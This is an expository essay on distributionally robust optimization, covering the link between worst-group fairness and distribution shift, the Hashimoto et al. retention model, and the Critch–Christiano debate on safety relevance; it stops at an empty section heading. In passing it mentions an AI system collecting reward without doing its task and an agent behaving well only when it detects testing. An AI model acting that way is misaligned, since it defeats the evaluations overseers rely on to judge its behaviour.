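# Distributionally robust optimization as a link between group fairness and distribution shift

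## Groups, shifted data and worst-case training: the basic ideas

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method of fitting statistical models that minimizes error in the worst of a set of cases specified in advance, whereas ordinary training minimizes average error over the training data. Between 2018 and 2020, machine learning researchers used DRO for two purposes that seem quite different: protecting minority groups from models that work well only for the majority, and keeping models reliable when the data in use differ from the training data.

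Some researchers took this overlap as a sign that fairness and AI safety share a technical problem. However, two problems can have the same formula and still need different solutions, and a method that works on photographs of birds may do nothing to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

### Loss and the average

A model here is a rule that takes an input $x$ (such as a loan application) and predicts a label $y$ (such as whether the applicant will repay). A loss function $\ell$ assigns each prediction a number, which is larger for worse predictions. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Training means searching for values of the model's adjustable settings, its parameters $\theta$, that make the loss small.

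Small on which data? Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, compare a probability distribution to a fixed table. Each row describes a possible individual, and each row has a weight, with the weights summing to one. Nobody has the whole table. What people have is $n$ training examples, which they usually treat as random draws from it. Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the parameters with the lowest mean loss on those examples:

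$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

If a group makes up 2% of the data, a model can be wrong about every member of it and lose only two percentage points of average accuracy. In fairness work the groups are usually legally protected categories such as race or sex, but the same mathematics applies to groups that aren't made up of people. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) grouped bird photographs by type of bird and background. One group, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

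### How data can shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. One way to sort shifts starts from the fact that a joint distribution splits into two factors, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$: how often each input occurs, and how the label depends on the input. Under covariate shift only $p(x)$ changes. A lender starts to receive more applications from young people, but applicants with a given file repay as often as before. The other possibility is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, so that the same file now goes with a different chance of repayment. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this concept shift and, in its strict form, holds $p(x)$ constant. (Real shifts often change both factors.)

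A change in the label relation is harder to handle than covariate shift, because old data may contain little information about the new relation. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is common in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, while changes in the label relation are common in tabular data, because variables are missing. The definitions of these shifts are still changing. For example, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) pairs old inputs with new ones by a lowest-cost matching and then compares the label distributions within the pairs.

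A second way to sort shifts starts from groups, or "domains". Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treat the training data as a mixture of domain distributions $P_d$ with shares $q_d$:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d.$$

In subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion. In one example, a model classifies land use in satellite images with 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. Its overall accuracy falls as the share of images from Africa rises, even if nothing changes within either continent.

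In domain generalization, the test domains do not appear in training. For example, a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals is used at another hospital, or an animal classifier is used on images from new camera traps. Koh and colleagues also note that researchers typically try to minimize the largest error over the test domains for subpopulation shift, but the average error for unseen domains.

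These two classifications overlap, because a subpopulation shift can look like a change in the relation between features and labels when the features do not reveal group membership. Suppose that, among people with identical loan files, 80% of group 1 repay and 40% of group 2 do. If group 1 makes up 90% of these people, their overall repayment rate is 76%. If its share falls to 30%, the rate falls to 52%. So $p(y\mid x)$ has changed for the population as a whole, although it has not changed within either group. If the file had revealed the group, $p(y\mid x)$ would have stayed the same, and the shift would have been pure covariate shift.

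### Conditions for fairness between groups

Group fairness conditions compare a model's decisions or errors across groups. Let $A$ be the group, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat Y$ the decision. In lending, for example, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay and $\hat Y=1$ means the loan is approved.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)$. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) give two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could satisfy it by approving creditworthy people in one group and carelessly chosen people in the other, so long as the percentages match. And if repayment rates differ between groups, the condition rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay.

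Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

For $y=1$ this equalizes the true positive rate, the share of repayers who get a loan. For $y=0$ it equalizes the false positive rate, the share of defaulters who get one. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only the $y=1$ equality. The fairness gap is the difference between groups in the chosen rate.

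Calibration within groups concerns a score $R$ instead of a yes-or-no decision. It requires, for example, that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay in every group. Sufficiency is slightly looser and requires only that people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group, whatever that rate is. Barocas and colleagues show that renaming the scores is enough to turn sufficiency into calibration within groups. They also point out that ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency if the inputs contain enough information to identify the group.

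A classifier can't in general satisfy all of these criteria at once. Suppose a lender's classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, so that equalized odds holds exactly. If half of group 1 would repay but only a fifth of group 2 would, then 80% of approved applicants repay in group 1 and 50% in group 2. Approval therefore implies a different chance of repayment in each group, and sufficiency fails for the decision. Barocas and colleagues prove more generally that if the groups differ in their rates of positive outcomes and the classifier makes any false positives, equalized odds and sufficiency can't both hold for its decisions. One therefore has to define fairness before claiming that a training method achieves it.

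Worst-group loss is a different sort of criterion. It is the largest average loss that any group suffers, and lower is better. It doesn't ask for equality. Error rates of 10% and 30% beat 35% and 35%, although the second pair has no gap at all. That is arguably a point in its favour, since a model can close a gap by levelling down, that is, by making the better-served group worse off and helping nobody. (Refusing every loan satisfies equalized odds perfectly.)

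A low worst-group error rate, however, guarantees little about the conditions above. Suppose a model makes 18 mistakes in each of two groups of 100 applicants, and each group has 50 repayers. In group 1 the mistakes are all repayers it rejects, while in group 2 they are all defaulters it approves. Accuracy is 82% in both groups, but the true positive rate is 64% in group 1 and 100% in group 2. It helps to split each group further by true outcome, as Sagawa and colleagues do when they define groups by attribute and label together, because the error rate in each cell is then a false negative or false positive rate. Minimizing the largest of these rates limits all of them but doesn't make them equal.

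### The worst distribution in a set

Worst-case optimization is older than its use in machine learning. Duchi's *Tutorial* (2020) on robustness and optimization gives the example of a production plan for two drugs. The plan that is best if the figures for the raw materials' composition are exact frequently loses 15–20% of its profit when two of those figures vary by 0.5% and 2%. A plan that allows for this variation provably loses no more than 6%.

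DRO applies the same thinking to the distribution of the data. One writes down an uncertainty set $\mathcal Q$, the distributions against which the model should have protection, and solves

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

For each model, the inner part of this formula finds the highest expected loss over the distributions in $\mathcal Q$. The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound, which can be treated here as the maximum. The outer part then chooses the model for which that highest loss is lowest. If $\mathcal Q$ contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to average-loss training. Duchi calls the choice of the set the "big question". Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad set can lead to overly pessimistic models, which are optimized for implausible distributions and do worse on likely ones.

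Group DRO uses prior knowledge to keep the set realistic. The set consists of every mixture of $m$ known groups, in any proportions. That is infinitely many distributions, but the worst of them is easy to find. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the model's expected loss on group $g$. Under a mixture with shares $q_1,\dots,q_m$, which are non-negative and sum to one, the expected loss is

$$q_1L_1(\theta)+q_2L_2(\theta)+\dots+q_mL_m(\theta).$$

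For any one model the $L_g$ are just numbers, and this is a weighted average of them. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when the whole weight sits there. So

$$\sup_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_gL_g(\theta)=\max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

With two groups, the possible shares form a line segment, with three a triangle, and with more a higher-dimensional simplex. Expected loss is a linear function of the shares, like a tilted plane over the triangle, so it is highest at a corner, where the population consists of a single group.

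This argument is the entire formal link between fairness and subpopulation shift. The right-hand side is a worst-group fairness objective, where the aim is to make the worst-served group as well off as possible. The left-hand side is a robustness objective, where the aim is to prepare for any change in the groups' shares. The two sides are equal for every model, so they rank all models identically.

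### One example with two models

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, illustrate the point with a majority and a minority that need different boundaries between two classes. Training a linear classifier to minimize average loss gives model A, which correctly classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. Training the same kind of classifier with DRO gives model B, which correctly classifies 83% of the majority and 82% of the minority.

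Suppose the majority makes up 90% of the training population and its share later falls to 30%.

| Error rate | Model A (average-loss) | Model B (DRO) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3% | 17% |
| Minority | 42% | 18% |
| Population mix 90/10 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| Population mix 30/70 | 30.3% | 17.7% |
| Worst possible mix | 42% | 18% |

Minimizing the worst group's error selects B, which is far more accurate for the minority and performs almost as well after the shift. But if the shift never comes, B makes more mistakes overall. Per thousand people in the original mix, it makes 24 fewer mistakes about the minority and 126 more about the majority. An average that weights the two groups equally doesn't show this increase. Using the accuracy figures in the earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021), B raises that average from 77.5% to 82.5%.

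The two models have the same overall error rate when the minority makes up about 37% of the population. If the people deploying the model were confident that the minority's share would never exceed 30%, they might apply DRO only to mixtures within that limit. A's worst error rate would then be 14.7% and B's 17.3%, so DRO would choose A, and the minority would again have a 42% error rate. The agreement between fairness and robustness depends on guarding against *every* mixture, including ones that nobody expects. Someone who cares about the minority has a reason to do that anyway, but someone who cares only about likely shifts may not.

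The example also assumes that someone knows the groups and can label the training examples by group, though the model doesn't need group labels in use. It assumes that only the groups' shares change, and that each model's error rate within each group stays constant. If the minority's circumstances change so that its old patterns no longer predict its outcomes, 18% no longer bounds B's error rate. The bound also doesn't apply to a third group that was absent from training, which is the situation in domain generalization. Some researchers try to handle that case by looking for patterns that hold in every training domain, an approach known as invariance.

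Plain DRO also assumes that the groups are similarly difficult. If one group's data come from bad cameras, its loss will stay high whatever the model does, and it will determine the maximum. Słowik and Bottou warn that plain DRO then makes the model much worse for all the other groups in return for small gains for that one. They propose subtracting a group-specific allowance from each loss before taking the maximum, for instance the lowest loss a model could reach if it served that group alone. Whoever sets these allowances decides how much worse a model may acceptably work for one group than for another.

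## Who claimed that fairness and safety share a technical problem

Hardly anyone made the full argument that fairness and safety share a technical problem in a single work. Safety researchers listed distribution shift among their problems, and machine learning researchers discussed minority groups and shifted data in the same papers. Writers who urged fairness and safety researchers to cooperate mostly had other common ground in mind.

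### Distribution shift as a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning systems, and group fairness is not one of them. Two arise when a system has the wrong objective, so that it causes harmful side effects or finds a way to collect its reward without doing the task. A third arises when the objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. The other two arise during learning, when the system may behave badly because it explores unsafely or because the data distribution shifts.

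An accident, in this sense, happens when a designer has a task in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. This definition covers many fairness failures. If a company builds a speech recognizer for everybody and it unexpectedly fails on a minority accent, that failure is an accident. But the definitions leave some things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) pairs three of the five problems with real cases and looks for difficulties that the original framework doesn't adequately address.

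In *Concrete AI safety problems*, a short post on the same list, OpenAI asks whether systems can be robust to changes in the data "or at least fail gracefully". Failing gracefully is a different goal from DRO's. A tumour detector that flags an unfamiliar slide and passes it to a pathologist fails gracefully, even if its own diagnosis would have been wrong. DRO gives no guarantee about cases outside its uncertainty set, so even if DRO worked perfectly, it would solve only part of the problem that safety researchers described in 2016.

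### A safety grant and two papers

The most direct link between AI safety and the DRO papers is funding. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records a grant of $1,337,600, which the funder recommended in May 2017 under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The grant was for four years of research by Liang, a Stanford professor, and three graduate students. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the project.

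He intended to start with some of the following topics:

- robustness against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a model fail;
- verification of the implementation of machine learning systems;
- calibrated uncertainty, or "knowing what you don't know";
- the use of natural language to specify rewards and goals.

Group fairness was not among them, and neither was DRO.

Liang thought researchers could make measurable progress on these topics and that the general principles were "reasonably likely" to be relevant to global catastrophic risks. According to the grant page, the impact on those risks would be much harder to evaluate than the progress itself. Liang also expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to advanced AI, which might bring more and better researchers into the field.

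Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems and approaches were most promising. It decided to keep his research directions relatively open and discuss the disagreements over time, so a fairness paper was still possible even though fairness wasn't on the initial list.

Two papers partly motivated by fairness followed. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used DRO to protect unlabelled minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues then applied group DRO to labelled groups. Liang is an author of both papers, and both acknowledge funding from "an Open Philanthropy Project Award" without specifying which one. The 2017 grant is the obvious candidate because both papers appeared while it was running, but this is an inference.

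Neither paper claims to reduce catastrophic risk. Hashimoto and colleagues write about products such as speech recognizers and text autocomplete, and they take their moral argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. About robustness, they say only that their algorithm induces it and that it "can be viewed as a benefit in and of itself". They also call the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the minorities it implicitly protects may differ from the demographic groups known to suffer from historical and societal bias.

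In their introduction, Sagawa and colleagues give two reasons to worry about a model that is accurate on average but fails on unusual examples. It may treat people inequitably, or it may rely on spurious correlations. In their discussion, they mention other shifts that researchers could express through groups, including batch effects in biology, artefacts in medical images and differences in patient demographics. Their claim is about ordinary reliability, and demographic groups are one case among several.

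Fairness conflicts with robustness to outliers, so anyone who says that fairness and robustness are the same problem has to specify the kind of robustness. Classical robust statistics rejects outliers because they may be errors or the work of an adversary. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues instead gives more weight to examples with high loss, because they may come from a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that an adversary can create a cluster of high-loss examples that looks just like a minority group. They considered it an open question whether an algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to such examples.

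### Calls for the two communities to cooperate

While this work was under way, several writers objected to the idea that present-day harms and the risks of advanced AI compete for attention. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, republished by the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2018) responded to people who call superintelligence a distraction from problems such as algorithmic bias. She found little competition for funding or talent, but thought the conflict over media attention was more serious.

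Krakovna names interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs) and adversarial examples as technical problems that matter in both the immediate and the longer term. She mentions algorithmic bias only as a present-day concern, and she doesn't mention DRO, distribution shift or fairness methods. She also says that funding for the two areas is growing and barely overlaps, and that donors such as Open Philanthropy would be unlikely to fund safety work that doesn't generalize to advanced systems. The fairness paper appeared later that year with an acknowledgement of Open Philanthropy, so the funding overlapped at least a little.

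Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued more broadly in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that people concerned with the long term should pay attention to current research directions, policies and collaborations, because these could significantly affect long-term outcomes. They also argued that people working on immediate problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term. The paper cites the 2016 list of safety problems, but its abstract doesn't mention DRO or robustness.

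Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, questioned the division between near-term and long-term concerns about AI. In their view, these labels run together how advanced an AI system is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they might be, which can combine in many ways. For instance, injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate might have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, which would be a long-term effect of a near-term capability. This example connects fairness with the long term through the persistence of social harm, and Prunkl and Whittlestone don't name DRO or robustness as shared technical work either.

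Their four dimensions show how far the hope about safety extrapolates from the DRO experiments. A claim about catastrophic risk concerns more advanced systems than the existing ones in those experiments, and effects that are more extreme and much less certain than those researchers can measure now.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) later made a more explicit technical claim, though about shift and safety rather than fairness. It matches particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems. It asserts that a method for one cause of shift can achieve a concrete safety goal, and that researchers can adapt methods in both directions where the definitions are consistent. Consistent definitions are a good reason to try one problem's method on the other, but they don't show that it will work.

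### Critch's dissent

Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, thought that robustness and fairness differed greatly in their value for safety. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he scored ten research areas by how much they help prevent AI from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Five of the ten areas appear here. A higher neglect score means technical progress falls further short of what Critch thinks the area needs.

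| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 | 7/10 |

Out-of-distribution robustness means reliable performance on data unlike the training data. Critch argues that technology companies will pay for it whatever safety researchers do, because they need it to sell products. (The group DRO paper fits this claim, since Toyota Research Institute also helped to fund it.) He therefore expects progress to mostly help companies deploy more AI sooner, though he does not deny that AI systems need robustness. He also thinks robustness researchers seldom reflect at length on human values or the structure of society,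 and that this leaves them unaware of the consequences of what they help to build.

Critch's case for fairness research rests largely on what he calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures on AI developers, such as the demand that AI be fair or that it not cause human extinction. A company can resist a demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it, but this is harder to say when the necessary algorithms already exist than when they are ten years of research away. So a researcher who publishes a working solution makes it easier to turn the demand into a law or a professional standard. Critch thinks fairness research does this for an existing demand, and that each success makes AI as a field easier to govern.

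His other reasons are that fairness research gets computer scientists to think about values that serve a whole society and about the social context of their inventions, and that it may work against the concentration of power. He also says it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving all of humanity a say.

Critch's argument does not depend on fairness and safety sharing a formula, and it would apply even if no fairness algorithm had any direct use in making advanced AI safe. The fairness papers he recommends include work on the trade-offs between fairness definitions and on algorithms in the public sector, but no DRO paper.

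DRO is hard to place in his ranking because the same algorithm belongs to both areas, and the scores are largely predictions about what people will do with the research. A carmaker might use DRO to get a driver-assistance system ready for sale a year early, which is the sort of effect behind the 1/10. The 6/10 reflects effects such as a regulator citing DRO as evidence that speech recognition can work for every accent.

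### Replies to Critch

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 list, questioned the economics in a comment on Critch's survey. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a product once its reliability reaches some fixed level. If they do, better robustness research makes the release earlier but the released product no more reliable.

Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Without new research, it might release one with 4 for reliability and 6 for speed. If research adds two points of reliability, the company could release one with 6 for reliability and 4 for speed. The system may still come out earlier, but it would be more reliable.

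Critch accepted this description of his assumption and defended it. He thought reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that one can roughly treat it as the only factor. Progress on robustness therefore "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time". He said he wasn't telling people to fear robustness research, but he didn't consider it a particularly valuable contribution to humanity's long-term fate.

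Neither of them offered data, and the answer probably varies between products. But the argument from commercial incentives is weaker for worst-group robustness than for average reliability, because a company can sell a product that works well on average but serves a small group of customers badly. Those customers may then leave, and Hashimoto and colleagues describe how losing their data from the next round of training can make the next model even worse for them. Companies may therefore underfund the kind of robustness that DRO provides. That would make DRO research less redundant than Critch's argument implies, though it wouldn't show that the research prevents catastrophes.

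Another disagreement concerned how hard the robustness problem is. Critch imagines a million operations, such as a person delegating a task to an AI system or one AI system upgrading another. To be even 55% sure that none of them leads to disaster, one would have to be about 99.99994% sure of each. He asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times if it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting, but the setting keeps changing. He calls this a special case of out-of-distribution robustness.

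Christiano replied that this is basically the goal of the field that Critch had rated 1/10. He wrote that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognized as a problem if they had seen it in training. On that view, robustness is central to safety. If Critch is right that the worst risks come from interactions among many AI systems and institutions, making each system behave as it did in training helps much less.

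This exchange supports work on robustness in general more than it supports DRO. In the earlier two-group example, the DRO model still misclassified 18% of the minority. These errors are far less serious than a catastrophe, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but an 18% error rate falls far short of the reliability that Critch's million operations would require.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that a governance demand usually takes the form "make your AI systems satisfy property P", where P is something vague, such as fairness. Developers would have to work out which behaviour counts as P, train the system to produce it, and then use robustness methods to ensure that the system still has P in new situations. This comes closer than any of the bridging papers to saying that fairness needs robustness and that existential safety may benefit from the combination.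 It also means that robustness research, too, can help legitimize governance demands, which was Critch's main reason for rating fairness so highly. Another commenter, Nisan, similarly suggested that alignment research might legitimize the demand that companies not release products that do things literally no one wants.

Daniel Filan objected to the other half of the comparison, arguing that many governance demands are unjust or ineffective. For example, established companies may capture their regulator and get rules that are lenient for them and strict for new competitors. Research that makes such a demand easier to meet does not help safety. Filan thought that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably improve existential safety, because almost everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased about the dangers. But he wanted researchers to choose which demands to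 support. That seems right, and it means that a single score for all fairness research hides a lot of variation.

### The formal, practical and safety claims

The formal claim is that fairness and distribution shift share a formula. For group DRO, the argument about weighted averages in the previous section proves it, but only for worst-group loss and changes in the shares of known groups. (Researchers have also drawn formal parallels between other fairness conditions and methods for unseen domains, and each of those needs its own argument.)

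The practical claim is that one method solves both problems. This doesn't follow from the formal claim, which is about expected losses over whole distributions, while training uses a limited number of examples. A model can fit every group in the training data and still fail on new members of one of them. The chosen groups must also match the people at risk and the shifts that later occur. To support the practical claim, a trained model would have to do better for its worst-served group than a model trained to minimize average loss, and also hold up better when real data shift. It should also beat simpler remedies, such as giving small groups more weight.

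The safety claim, that the method reduces risks from advanced AI, could be false even if the practical claim is true. For DRO to prevent a harmful action, the uncertainty set has to include the circumstances in which the system would take it, and the loss function has to reflect the harm. If an AI agent behaves well whenever it can tell that it is being tested, a low loss on every group of test cases is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Critch's objection also applies, since a method that makes systems more reliable might not reduce the overall risk if companies respond by deploying them sooner. His own case for fairness research does not depend on any of the three claims.

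## Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but these labels are often unavailable. Developers of speech recognizers seldom know their users' accents. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, religion or sex, as Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. Hashimoto and colleagues designed their method for this situation. The developer needs to know only a lower limit on the size of any group that deserves protection, such as 20% of users, and not who belongs to which group or how many groups there are.

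### How a fair start can become unfair

Hashimoto and colleagues considered services that developers repeatedly retrain on data from current users. Rawls thought that putting the worst-off first would also make a society stable, because the worst-off would then have reason to support it. Badly served users of software, however, can leave, and developers then retrain the service without their data.

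In the model, the number of users from group $k$ changes from one round to the next as follows:

$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}}=\nu(R_k)\,\lambda_k+b_k.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the current expected number of users in group $k$, $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction who stay (which falls as the loss rises), and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

Suppose a service has to predict a single number $\theta$ for everybody, with loss $(\theta-z)^2$, where $z$ is a person's true value. Everyone in one group has $z=-1$, and everyone in the other has $z=+1$. Minimizing the average loss sets $\theta$ to the mean of $z$. If the groups are equally large, the mean is 0 and everybody has a loss of 1. Suppose also that a fraction $e^{-R}$ of each group stays, where $R$ is the group's loss, and that equal numbers of newcomers join each group to replace the people who leave. At a loss of 1,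 37% of each group stays, so neither group has an advantage.

If chance makes the first group larger by a small fraction $\delta$ and the second smaller by the same fraction, the mean moves to $-\delta$. The first group's loss falls to about $1-2\delta$, and its retention rises by a factor of about $1+2\delta$. Its number of returning users therefore rises by a fraction of about $3\delta$, of which $\delta$ comes from the group's larger size and $2\delta$ from its higher retention. Returning users make up about $1/e$, or 37%, of the next round and the newcomers are evenly balanced, so the new imbalance is $3\delta/e$, or about $1.10\delta$. The imbalance grows by about 10% a round at first, and the service eventually predicts the mean of one group.

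Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition. With $K$ groups of equal size and equal loss, the fair state is unstable if

$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\nabla L^{\top}\big)>\frac{1-\nu(R)}{-\nu'(R)/K}.$$

The left side measures how much a small change in the groups' shares can change their losses. $\nabla L$ contains the slope of each group's loss with respect to $\theta$, $H$ is the curvature of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. In the example, the slopes are 2 and $-2$ and the curvature is 2, so the left side is 4. The right side measures how large an effect the flow of users can offset, and here it is $2(e-1)$, about 3.4. The fair state is unstable because the left side is larger.

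Slightly oddly, the imbalance would shrink if users were less patient. If only $e^{-1.5R}$ of them stayed, it would fall by about 11% a round, because the evenly balanced newcomers would make up more of each round. But some losses are unstable however users behave. With the loss $|\theta-z|$, training picks the median, so even the slightest majority moves $\theta$ all the way to the larger group's value.

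### From a group's size to a guarantee

Let $P$ be the distribution of all users' data and $P_g$ the distribution for a group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of users. The density ratio $w=dP_g/dP$ is how many times as common an example is in the group as in the whole population. Since the group is part of the population, $w$ can't exceed $1/\alpha$, which is 5 for a group that makes up 20% of users.

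An unknown group is thus one particular reweighting of the data, and Hashimoto and colleagues guard against all reweightings of limited size. Their uncertainty set is a chi-square ball, which contains every distribution whose density ratio satisfies $\mathbb E_P[(w-1)^2]\le r$. They chose this set because it is easy to optimize over and because it did better in their tests than similar sets. The highest expected loss over the ball equals

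$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+C\sqrt{\mathbb E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\},$$

where $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't, and $C$ depends on the radius $r$. Examples with a loss below $\eta$ drop out entirely, while the excess above $\eta$ counts squared. In practice one fixes $\eta$, trains the model on the squared excess with ordinary gradient methods, and tries several values of $\eta$.

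A few lines of algebra show why this protects a group that nobody has identified. For any $\eta$,

$$\mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell]=\eta+\mathbb E_P[w(\ell-\eta)]\le\eta+\mathbb E_P[w(\ell-\eta)_+]\le\eta+\sqrt{\mathbb E_P[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}.$$

The first inequality replaces negative terms by zero, and the second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Because $w\le1/\alpha$ and the average of $w$ is 1, $\mathbb E_P[w^2]\le1/\alpha$. Therefore

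$$\mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell]\le\eta+\frac{1}{\sqrt\alpha}\sqrt{\mathbb E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}.$$

For $\alpha=0.2$, the factor is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The bound holds for every group that makes up at least 20% of users, including groups defined by several attributes at once.

Hashimoto and colleagues give a much larger constant, $C=\sqrt{2(1/\alpha-1)^2+1}$, which is about 5.74 for $\alpha=0.2$. It is larger for two reasons. First, their proof replaces $|w-1|$ by its largest possible value, 4, for every example, which gives a radius of 16. A radius of 4 is enough, because $w$ can't be 5 everywhere if its average is 1. Second, the factor of 2 in their formula belongs to a convention that puts ½ in front of the chi-square divergence, but their definition has no ½. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) applies the ½ consistently and gets 4.12.

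The larger constants give valid but very cautious bounds. By the sharper argument, 5.74 is the right factor for a group that makes up one in 33 users, or 3%. If a classifier is wrong about 10% of people, a group containing a fifth of the population can have an error rate of at most 50%, which happens only if all the mistakes fall on its members. A factor of 2.24 gives a bound of 70% for this group, while 4.12 and 5.74 give only the trivial bound of 100%.

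A simpler bound is the average loss of the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of people, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is exactly 50% here, and Zhai and colleagues show that it is never looser than the chi-square bound. But once $\eta$ is fixed, $C$ does not affect which model training produces, so the looseness of the chi-square bound matters mainly to someone who relies on the theory to choose $\eta$.

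### A simulation and an autocomplete study

In their first experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classification task with two groups of equal size. One straight boundary works well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone does no better than chance on the other. Each round, a thousand new users from each group arrive, and users leave in proportion to the errors the model makes on them.

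With average-loss training, one group fell behind by chance, and in most runs its accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds. With DRO, the group's accuracy held at about 80%. The threshold was $\eta=0.95$, so under the loss used, an example counted only if the model gave its correct label a probability below 39%. The threshold was chosen for a minority of 20% of users, but minority accuracy stayed at 75% even when that group made up only 1%.

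The second experiment used real people. Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained one system with each method at each of five shares of African-American English, from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with one of the ten systems, which gave 1,000 responses. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the majority.

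However, this study simulated user turnover instead of observing it. Hashimoto and colleagues defined "retention" as the share of workers who said they would use the suggestions for their own writing, and put those answers into their equation. The workers also weren't necessarily speakers of the dialect they typed. Their comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference that the training loss didn't include. So the study is decent evidence that DRO can improve autocomplete for text in a minority dialect, but much weaker evidence about how a user base changes over time.

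Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied feedback of a different kind, in which people change their own data in response to the model. They prove that repeated DRO settles on a stable model if the loss is well-behaved and people's data don't react too strongly. The theorem doesn't say that the stable model is fair. In their synthetic test, with an 80/20 split and the weakest reaction, DRO raised the minority's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.67 and lowered the majority's from 0.89 to 0.69. Per thousand people, that is 26 fewer mistakes about the minority and 165 more about the majority. (Even Rawls's defenders might hesitate at that price, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach inherits the old criticism of Rawls as extremely risk-averse.)

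### Error rates contain too little information

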